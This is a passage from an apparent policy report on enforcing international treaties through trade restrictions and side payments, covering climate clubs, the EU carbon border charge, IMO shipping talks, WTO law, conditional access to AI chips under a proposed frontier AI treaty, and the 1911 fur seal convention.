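No climate club has yet imposed tariffs on outsiders. Unger, in *Climate club politics*, reviewed 136 publications and found that most analyse hypothetical clubs. The Climate Club that the G7 countries started has grown to 46 members, but many clubs of this kind mainly exchange information. Barrett suggested in 2008 that governments might hold back because a penalty has to be severe to change a reluctant state's mind, but threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. Outsiders may also deny that the members have any right to tell them what to do, and respond with a trade war.

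### Tuna, wildlife, waste and oil tankers

Several treaties outside climate policy restrict trade with non-parties or make outsiders follow their rules. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas sets catch limits for its members, but in the 1990s ships registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama were catching bluefin tuna outside those limits. In 1996 the commission told its members to stop importing bluefin from the three countries. This cut their fleets off from Japan, which was a member and the main buyer. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005.

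The order of events suggests that the bans helped, at least with Panama. But shipowners can easily register their ships in another country, and the commission later had to recommend bans on tuna from other countries, including Cambodia and Bolivia. The three original targets were also small states that had little stake in tuna beyond registering the ships and could not have done much to retaliate against Japan.

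The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), signed in 1973, has a milder rule. Members may trade in protected species with a non-member if the non-member's authorities issue documents comparable to the treaty's own permits. A non-member that wants to trade therefore has to do much of what members do, but has no vote on which species the treaty protects. The United Arab Emirates left CITES in 1988 but rejoined in 1990, after the treaty's officials had recommended that members stop trading wildlife with it.

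The Basel Convention of 1989 forbids its members to trade hazardous waste with non-parties, but it lets them make separate agreements with outsiders if these protect the environment at least as well as the treaty does. Nearly every state has joined except the United States, which signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. It still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other countries under such agreements. The exception spared members a costly break with a major trading partner, but it also removed much of the United States' reason to join.

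MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, dates from 1973 and 1978. Its members must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own and can inspect any ship that enters their ports. Earlier rules had limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to catch. MARPOL required large new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which an inspector can see in port.

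A tanker that can't use the major ports is worth very little. As more states joined, a shipowner had fewer places to take a ship that broke the rules, whatever flag it flew. Port states also lost little by enforcing the rules, because a port that turned away one tanker could receive its oil from another. States with about 99 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage now belong to the treaty. The port rules affect shipowners directly, so they can change owners' behaviour even if the ship's home government never ratifies the treaty.

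### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took full effect in 2026, charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If the EU price is $80 a tonne and the producer has paid $30, the importer owes $50. A foreign government that raises its own carbon price can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

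*The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the charge as a unilateral version of a climate club. The article is based on Bruegel's *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), which covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that export more of the affected goods to the EU have announced significantly more carbon pricing policies since 2019, when the European Commission previewed the charge. A one-percentage-point increase in a country's exposure raises the probability that it adopts such a policy by about 2 per cent.

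This is some of the best evidence that trade pressure can change policy abroad, but the measure captures little about how strict a policy is, since a country can adopt a carbon price that is very low or covers few companies. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reported that no foreign partner had yet set up an additional national carbon market and that foreign producers had not changed their technology. The paper appeared before the EU began charging importers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Timothé Beaufils of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research says that Brazil and Turkey are already responding with carbon prices of their own.

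In modelling by Beaufils and colleagues, described in PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would adopt a carbon price of $100 a tonne to avoid the EU's carbon charge on imports. Global emissions would then fall by 691 million tonnes a year, compared with 399 million if nobody followed the EU. China would join only if the price were below $20. The United States might join if the charge covered more industries.

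The evidence and the model both suggest that the charge has most influence on fairly rich countries that trade heavily with Europe. Bruegel's researchers found that poorer countries had barely responded, probably because they lack the officials and money to run a carbon pricing system.

For most countries the penalty is also small. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, a paper for the European Central Bank, find that the effects could be sizeable for products such as iron, steel and aluminium but are slight relative to most trading partners' total exports to the EU. This is because a dollar's worth of goods usually contains little carbon. Bourany estimates about 0.3 kilograms, so a charge of $100 a tonne adds only about 3 cents to each dollar of goods. He calculates that a charge on carbon content would have to be $1,250 a tonne to put as much pressure on outsiders as his 50 per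 cent tariff.

Even this modest charge has caused friction. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned of a dispute in November. Britain, which will introduce a similar charge in 2027, has recognised India's carbon market, so Indian exporters may get credit for what they have paid at home, according to Open Magazine's *India’s Carbon Market Wins Recognition*. The EU's governments and Parliament, however, provisionally agreed on 1 December to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

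### When the outsider makes the threats

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have limited the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. The money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries, among others, clean up their shipping.

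The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, so members would have enforced it in their ports. Ships from a state that rejected it would still have had to follow the rules there. This gave opponents a strong reason to block the amendment rather than stay out of it.

In August, four members of Trump's cabinet declared that the United States would not accept any environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). The administration then threatened tariffs on countries that supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. When IMO members met in October to adopt the framework, 57 voted to adjourn for a year and 49 voted to continue (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*).

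The year's delay did not produce an agreement. The IMO's environment committee finished its next round of talks on 4 December 2026 without reconvening the session that was supposed to vote on the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote and said that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later.

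The members instead approved an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways. It leaves the new emissions targets open. Companies that miss them could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), but the United States still rejects any mandatory carbon price and proposes voluntary rewards instead.

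Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the framework, and Dominguez also blamed changes of government and unexpected conflicts. But the loss of support between April and October 2025 suggests that American threats changed some votes. The EU, China and Brazil backed the framework but didn't get it adopted. A state with a large enough market can threaten trade restrictions just as a treaty's members can, and it can do so before the treaty has any power to penalise outsiders.

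### What world trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to give each other's goods equal treatment and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports. Restricting trade with states outside a treaty can break both promises. Treaty members may accept this among themselves, but an outsider that belongs to the WTO keeps its WTO rights.

The members can rely on Article XX of the GATT, the WTO's agreement on trade in goods. Among other things, it permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own producers or consumers. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for domestic industry.

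The leading case concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their fleets protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource, but it found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had insisted on essentially its own methods. After the United States became more flexible, the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

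Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, conclude from this case that a club must let countries reach the shared goal in their own way. They also cite a dispute over palm oil, in which a WTO panel accepted that limiting greenhouse gas emissions can count as conserving a resource. They believe a panel would uphold their proposed club, which would put a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on most imports from outsiders, but they acknowledge that it raises unsettled legal questions. A tariff on nearly all goods is harder to defend as conservation than a charge on carbon. Nordhaus suggested amending WTO rules to allow his club, but Mavroidis and Tarr point out that previous amendments took about twenty years.

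Trade law therefore tends to favour the weaker penalties. A charge linked to the carbon in each product is easier to justify than a general tariff, but it usually puts much less pressure on governments. The rules on equal treatment also limit deals with individual countries. *Carbon Tax Exemption for Canada Would Break World Trade Rules, EU Law* (Beer, 2026) reports that the EU could not legally exempt Canada from its border charge.

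A separate exception, Article XXI, lets a state take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether those circumstances existed, but the United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. Governments could more plausibly use this exception for a technology with military uses than for refrigerators or tuna. But the more they use it, the more likely their rivals are to see a safety treaty as a security alliance against them.

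Legal risk probably matters less than political risk. No WTO member has brought a case against trade restrictions that an environmental treaty required. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a state that loses a case can often prevent a binding result by appealing. An outsider with a large market can also retaliate without first winning a case.

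### Which outsiders can a trade threat move?

The restricted trade has to be worth more to the outsider than what the treaty asks it to give up. Panama gave up little by accepting rules on tuna, whereas the oil producers in Bourany's model would rather lose much of their trade than accept a high carbon tax. The outsider must also have few alternatives to trading with members. The tuna ban worked because Japan was the dominant buyer, and MARPOL became harder to avoid as fewer ports remained outside it. If an important supplier or buyer stays out of the treaty, it can take over the trade that members give up.

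Members must be willing to bear the cost of the restrictions for as long as the outsider stays out of the treaty. This is easiest if they gain from the restrictions, as the ozone treaty's members did, or can replace the lost trade cheaply, as ports that turned away one tanker could by receiving another. Members must also apply the restrictions to parties that break the rules. Otherwise, as Barrett notes, a state could escape them by joining and then doing nothing.

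Finally, no outsider should be strong enough to make restricting its trade too painful for treaty members. Trade threats sometimes work even against the United States. After it imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, the WTO ruled against it, and the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett uses the case to show that a credible threat can work without being carried out. But the EU had legal authority to retaliate, the United States wanted to remain in the WTO, and giving in meant only removing some protection for one industry.

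A frontier AI treaty that included both the United States and China could meet these conditions for many third states. Those states would find it hard to replace both countries' markets and technology, including AI chips, and few could retaliate effectively. If only one of the two joined, third states could turn to the other.

The conditions look much worse against the main rival. The United States and China can each do serious damage to the other's trade, and each has more at stake in AI than Panama had in tuna. In Aarne and Petrie's example, which sets the value of life under the treaty at 1, the leading state needed between 0.08 and 0.44 more to join, depending on how highly it valued winning. The upper figure is far more than a loss of trade could plausibly impose. A trade penalty would also have to do its damage before the race was over, since a state that expected to dominate its rivals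 afterwards would have little reason to fear losing their trade.

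## Could access to AI chips and markets be made conditional on joining?

Advanced AI chips are unusually well suited to trade threats because states outside a treaty want them and can't easily get them elsewhere. Several AI treaty proposals would deny the chips to states that don't join. But the United States already withholds many of them from China, its main rival, so there is less left to threaten China with.

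### Who makes AI chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and one step in making them depends on a single company. The table combines figures from Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty against superintelligence, and from O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024).

| Step | Suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia designs the vast majority | United States |
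| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Fabricating the processors | TSMC makes about 90 per cent; Samsung and Intel are its main competitors | Taiwan; South Korea and the United States |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies | Mostly South Korea |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Each item that the main nuclear suppliers agree to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could restrict them without disturbing most of the electronics trade.

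According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The US government also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology, which gives it more control than the country's share of manufacturing would suggest.

Taiwan complicates any treaty that includes China, because Beijing regards the island as its own territory and would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

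### How a treaty could restrict access

The most detailed scheme is the certification system that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. To be certified, a state would have to adopt and enforce common rules, such as licensing data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and AI models to those states.

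Each member would write these restrictions into its own law, and the body could require this for certification. The restrictions would then stay in force unless governments agreed to lift them. This reduces the credibility problem in the ten-state example, where members that had cut off an outsider would benefit from resuming trade. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if one of the largest markets left.

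They cite aviation and banking as precedents. China's aviation law, for example, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded to fight money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. That suggests governments will change their laws to keep access to foreign markets, although nobody knows how much money laundering the changes prevented.

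Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict only exports. Its members would not sell large quantities of the best chips to a state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. They would build up to this over four phases:

- They would give each chip an identity number and record its owner. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
- They would trace each chip from seller to buyer and audit a random sample.
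- They would require security features on the chips, such as a way to check their location.
- Finally, they would withhold chips from states outside the agreement.

O'Keefe's plan adds a reward for joining. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the most dangerous models away from outsiders. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access.

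Of these plans, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has the harshest terms and is the only one that starts with both the United States and China as members. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need both founders' consent to buy chipmaking equipment. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could go on producing chips long after its owner had left the treaty. Outsiders would normally be unable to buy either the chips or the equipment.

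Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is more than a decade old, and the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and computers, so the penalty would affect far more than AI. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members stopped that too.

Scher and colleagues would have an international body authorise and track every sale of AI chips. The other plans would leave export licences to national authorities, though *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an international council set common criteria, including who the buyer is, what the chips are for and how many the buyer wants. Without common criteria, an outsider could look for the most lenient seller. Trager and colleagues note that existing export-control groups deal with this through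 a "no undercut" policy, under which members don't make a sale that another member has refused.

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for companies instead of states. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Like the port rules for oil tankers, this can change how foreign companies behave even if their governments never sign a treaty. The Act is less certain to affect how companies develop models. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers developers' internal tests, and a developer that valued secret progress more than European sales could stay out of the EU market.

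### The controls in force in late 2026

The closest thing to a real trial of conditional chip access was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule sorted every country into one of three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to give countries and companies the best American models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures.

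The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The scheme therefore never tested whether other governments would change their laws to get chips. Its reversal also showed that a single sponsor can drop such a scheme quickly, which gives other governments a reason to wait before meeting its conditions.

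Washington has also relaxed some restrictions on direct sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. The conditions include that buyers screen out unauthorised remote users and that every shipment is independently tested. The change made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's newest chips, but Chinese orders have been weak.

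In November BIS tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips for their own data centres had been able to use them in foreign ones. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

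Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a unit that converts to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 760 chips could carry out 10^24 operations, the most their treaty would allow in one training run, in about 15 days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than four years. The American rule is thus aimed at keeping Chinese companies from the largest training runs, and it allows many runs that a superintelligence treaty would ban.

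The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that some would end up in China. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them.

On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. If the draft takes effect, China will also be able to make access to its AI technology conditional on what other states do.

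### A small state that wants chips

Joining a treaty would be a small burden for a small state that has no frontier developer but wants a national data centre. The state would have to license the data centre and prevent anyone from using it for forbidden training, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could do the monitoring for states that lack the staff. If the state stayed out, it would lose access to the best chips and could not retaliate.

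Chips also go out of date quickly. Belfield points out that stockpiling helps only briefly, because a state that wants to keep up needs each new generation. The threat of losing access therefore remains useful after a state has joined, as long as it still depends on the same suppliers.

The November rule will provide some evidence of how strong such a threat is. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator in Malaysia may have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next delivery of chips. If most operators give up the customers, that would show how much they depend on American technology. It would be weaker evidence of how governments would respond, because they might resist changing their laws more readily than companies resist dropping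 customers.

Withholding chips from countries that don't join would also make it harder for AI developers to avoid the treaty's rules by moving. Belfield warns of "compute havens", which would use lax rules to attract them, as tax havens attract money. But a country can't host frontier training without a large supply of chips.

### A middle power with an AI industry

Middle powers are in a stronger position. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials or memory that a chip ban would depend on. The other members can hardly threaten these suppliers with such a ban and will have to persuade them to give up sales.

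A country that mainly buys chips, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, is easier to pressure. But a treaty would require more of it than of a small state, since its developers would face tests or limits. Such a country might see the treaty as a way for the leading states to protect their position. Belfield expects this complaint, which non-nuclear states have long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that could resent limits on their access.

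American policy gives such countries some reason for suspicion. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power. A government told to accept those safeguards for safety's sake would notice that they also protect the American lead.

Even so, many governments want to join the American technology network. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. This shows that access to American AI is attractive, but not that either state would limit its own AI development to get it.

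An import restriction could put more pressure on a middle power than a chip ban, because it would threaten the sales of that country's AI companies. Trager and colleagues would extend the restriction to goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, which could affect almost any exporter. That would be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer couldn't tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. The abandoned ozone rule on products made with CFCs had the same problem. Governments could more easily apply the restriction to AI services themselves, because they can identify the providers.

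### Why China is different

Existing controls on American chips weaken the threat to deny them to China if it refuses to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that these controls already limit China's access to compute without any agreement. If full access to American chips would be worth 3 units to China and the controls have already taken away 2, Washington could threaten to take away only the remaining 1.

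Washington could instead offer to restore the missing 2 if China joined. China's total incentive would still be 3, with a threat worth 1 and a reward worth 2. But carrying out the threat would weaken Washington's rival, while granting the reward would strengthen it. If Washington subtracts 0.7 of any Chinese gain from its own, as in the earlier example of relative gains, it would count restored access as a loss of 1.4. American companies would earn money from the sales, but the treaty would still have to make the United States considerably safer to be worthwhile.

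An effective treaty would make it less dangerous to reward China with chips. If inspectors could confirm that nobody was training models above the limit, China would use the extra chips mostly to run existing models. But China might leave the treaty and keep the chips. O'Keefe warns about benefits that a state can keep after breaking its promises. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's founders cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

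Belfield describes chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly receive a digital permission. Offering China these chips would be safer for the United States because it could later withdraw the reward. But that would also make the offer less attractive to China, which would be running part of its economy on hardware that its rival could switch off.

Beijing would also have to believe that joining would end the controls. Washington introduced them to slow Chinese AI, especially its military use, and would still have those reasons after China signed a safety treaty. Belfield argued in 2024 that his proposed agreement would leave China better off, because the controls then gave it no way to regain access to advanced chips. The January 2026 rule has since provided a way for some chips, without requiring any limit on Chinese AI development. That leaves Washington with less to offer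 in return for such a limit.

Weak orders for the H200 suggest that even this reward may be worth less to Beijing than its commercial value. China has good reason to steer its companies towards domestic suppliers, since buying American chips would make it dependent on them again. It might be keener on Nvidia's newest chips, but Washington would be most reluctant to sell those.

China's own chip industry will affect how long the leverage lasts. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expect demand for affordable AI services to speed up the switch to domestic chips. The article also concedes that frontier training faces challenges, which is notable because the newspaper has an interest in portraying American controls as futile. It cites a CNBC report that tighter controls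 could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Both effects are plausible, so the controls may hold China back for a few years while giving it a stronger reason to build a chip industry that would make them ineffective.

China can also retaliate. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other advanced equipment. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to firms at least half-owned by companies on its blacklists, and China announced broad new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met, each side suspended its measure for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) put the American suspension into effect. The episode shows that China can get the United States to suspend a trade restriction within weeks, and it would probably try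 the same against a treaty that restricted trade with it.

None of the chip proposals explains how other countries would put pressure on the United States, even though the leading state may be the harder one to recruit. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold chipmaking machines, processors and memory, but they rely on American protection. The EU could close its market to American models, but it would risk tariffs like those Washington threatened over the shipping framework. China probably has the strongest leverage of any country because of its rare earths, and it has so far used that leverage to get trade restrictions lifted.

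### Ways around the restrictions

The simplest way around a chip ban is smuggling. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion fairly small, and he thought random audits would probably detect diversion large enough to matter, because frontier training needs so many chips. A treaty could also require chips to answer an electronic signal as a check on their location, since a chip farther away than its owner claims takes slightly longer to reply.

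Developers can use distillation to get around chip controls without moving any chips. They train their own model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. One American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

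To stop distillation, members would have to restrict access to the models themselves. Scher and colleagues mention barring outsiders from using members' models over the internet, but an outsider could still get access through a customer in a member state. A broad ban would also cut off ordinary users, who pose little danger.

Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone can copy the weights once the developer publishes them. The leading ones are Chinese. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by early December the model ranked first among open-weight models in a ranking cited in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A state that lost access to American models could run Kimi instead. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, and the United States removed its own export control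 on model weights when it repealed the Diffusion Rule.

Open weights weaken the penalty for not joining most for countries that only want to use AI. A government still needs many chips to serve a downloaded model to millions of people, and even more to train a better one. Chip restrictions therefore remain a serious threat to a state that wants to develop frontier AI, even when losing access to models is only a weak threat.

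### Would trade law allow it?

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI products and chips appear compatible with WTO rules. The agreement on goods has exceptions for health and security, and there are similar exceptions for services, which are most of what AI companies sell. The rules on technical standards also favour requirements based on international standards, which the certifying body would supply.

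A WTO panel might still ask whether a restriction was necessary, weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributed to that aim and how much trade it blocked. Barring an untested model would probably be easier to defend than barring all of a country's AI products because its government had no testing law. Scher and colleagues' limits on ordinary chips would be harder to justify than either, unless members invoked national security.

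The security exception also covers action that states take to meet their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. A Security Council decision requiring the restrictions would therefore give them a very strong legal basis. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so this route would be open only once they had agreed. They could use it against third states but not against each other.

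### Should allies start without China?

A club of allies would have practical advantages. Its members control most of the supply chain and already cooperate on export controls. They trust one another more than they trust China, so they could share sensitive information about dangerous capabilities. They could also start sooner than a global body. Trager and colleagues add that a small club might encourage a wider agreement, because states that blocked a global treaty would know the club could go ahead without them.

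The club could make many third states a better offer of chips than China can at present. It could also test its rules and inspection methods before negotiating with Beijing. Belfield argues more modestly that maintaining the present controls keeps open the option of attaching safety conditions to them later.

One objection is that the club would leave out China, one of the two states that matter most. Its safety rules would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, which would strengthen the argument in Washington that restraint only helps China. Beijing would see American allies withholding chips and reasonably conclude that they meant to hold it back. It would then have more reason to build its own supply chain and to offer its chips and models to other countries the club had excluded. O'Keefe accepts that his plan would be seriously weakened if China made its own advanced chips and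 stayed outside the club.

The terms of entry could make the objection less serious. O'Keefe leaves open whether members would have to be democracies. If they did, China would gain nothing from the club by changing its behaviour. If the club instead published the safety standard that any state had to meet, and named the chip restrictions it would lift in return, Beijing could at least work out what joining was worth. Such an offer would also be easier to defend under trade law. But Washington would have to be willing to sell advanced chips to China once it met the standard, even if the two were still rivals.

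## When have side payments and treaty funds brought in reluctant states?

Payments are an obvious alternative to trade threats when a state is too powerful to punish, because a strong state can answer a threat with one of its own but has no reason to retaliate against an offer of payment. But somebody has to keep paying, and other states may learn that refusing is profitable.

### Paying a fifth state to join

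In the ten-state example, a fifth state joining the stable four-member treaty would raise the four members' combined payoff by 4, but its own payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. If the four paid it 3 to join, all five would be better off. The fifth state would end up with 4.5, and each of the four would have 0.75 after paying its share, instead of 0.5.

But the fifth member makes it safe for one of the original four to leave, because the other four would now keep cooperating without it. The state that left would get 4 instead of 0.75. The remaining members could then stop paying the newcomer, which would have to stay anyway because its departure would now end the cooperation.

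Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, showed that members can enlarge a treaty by paying others to join, but only with some form of commitment. With enough commitment, every state may join. In the example, suppose the first four states commit to staying in the treaty and paying others to join. Each of the other six needs just over 2.5 to join, so the four pay about 15 in total. All ten states then restrain themselves, and each of the four keeps about 2.75 after paying, up from 0.5.

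The weakness is that any of the four could get 9 by breaking its commitment, if the others kept theirs. Finus (2004) objects in *Modesty pays* that committed states will obviously cooperate more, and that assuming commitment contradicts the idea of a self-enforcing treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco acknowledge this conflict. A government can make its commitment more binding by paying in advance or writing the payments into law, though its successor may change the law.

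### Why differences between states help

Barrett is also sceptical. He argues that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a treaty's members can sustain if the treaty has to rely on threats they would really carry out. But in *International Cooperation for Sale* he finds that payments can do much more when states differ strongly in how much they care about the problem.

To see why, suppose restraint still costs each of the ten states 3.5, but only two of them suffer from the harm. Each of the two values any state's restraint at 2, and the other eight don't value it at all. Neither would spend 3.5 to gain 2, but together they gain 4 from each state's restraint, so they benefit from restraining themselves and paying the other eight to do the same. They spend about 35 in total and gain 40. Neither can free-ride, because the other would not continue alone.

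Now suppose a third state cares as much as those two. Any two of the three would carry on without the other, which would get 18 by staying out and about 8.3 by paying its share, so free-riding returns among the payers. Barrett thinks something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol. Its payments replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones. Finus reported in 2004 that large arrears had built up under both the Protocol and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

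Other models give similar results. Dong surveys the literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and finds that payments hardly help identical countries cooperate but often help unequal ones, although no general rule has emerged. Sartzetakis (2018) summarises a model in which countries that can pay each other cooperate more when the damage they suffer differs more.

### Four powers and the fur seals

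The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 is probably the clearest success for side payments. Fur seals feed across the North Pacific and breed on a few islands. The largest herd bred on the American Pribilof Islands, off Alaska, and another valuable herd bred on Russian islands. Japan had only a small herd. Canada, whose foreign policy Britain still conducted, had none, so its sealers hunted at sea.

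Hunting seals at sea was wasteful. On land, hunters could select young males, most of which the herd didn't need because one male can mate with about thirty females, but at sea they couldn't tell the sexes apart. The US House Committee on Foreign Affairs reported in *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912) that 50 to 85 per cent of the skins taken at sea came from females. Killing a nursing mother usually also killed her unborn pup and the one waiting on shore. The catch at sea from the Pribilof herd fell from nearly 62,000 skins in 1894 to about 12,700 in 1911. The catch on the islands, which had been around 100,000 in most years before 1890, fell to 12,006.

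The United States could not solve the problem alone. It seized Canadian ships until an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no right to, and in 1897 it banned its own citizens from sealing at sea. The tribunal also set a closed season and a protected zone around the islands, but these bound only British and American sealers. Japanese ships began hunting the Pribilof herd in 1901, and by 1911 at least 30 were at work, while the Canadian fleet had apparently disappeared. Because of this leakage, a deal with Britain would be useless without Japan.

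Britain held out for years on Canada's behalf. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan agreed to ban sealing at sea for one year if Britain joined, but Britain declined. According to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law in 1911, Britain wanted money for the Canadian sealers' losses. The United States refused to buy out a business that was no longer profitable and would eventually destroy itself by exterminating the seals. It did agree to pay part of Canada's share of future harvests in advance. Britain accepted this in February 1911, and all four powers signed the convention in July.

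The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* combined payments with a trade restriction:

- Each power banned its people from sealing at sea and closed its ports to ships that did so. Any party could seize an offending ship on the high seas, but only the ship's own country could try the crew.
- No party could admit skins from these herds unless the country that owned the breeding grounds had certified them.
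- The United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan gave 10 per cent of its own harvest to each of the other three.
- The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, and recovered the money by keeping skins of the same value from their shares.

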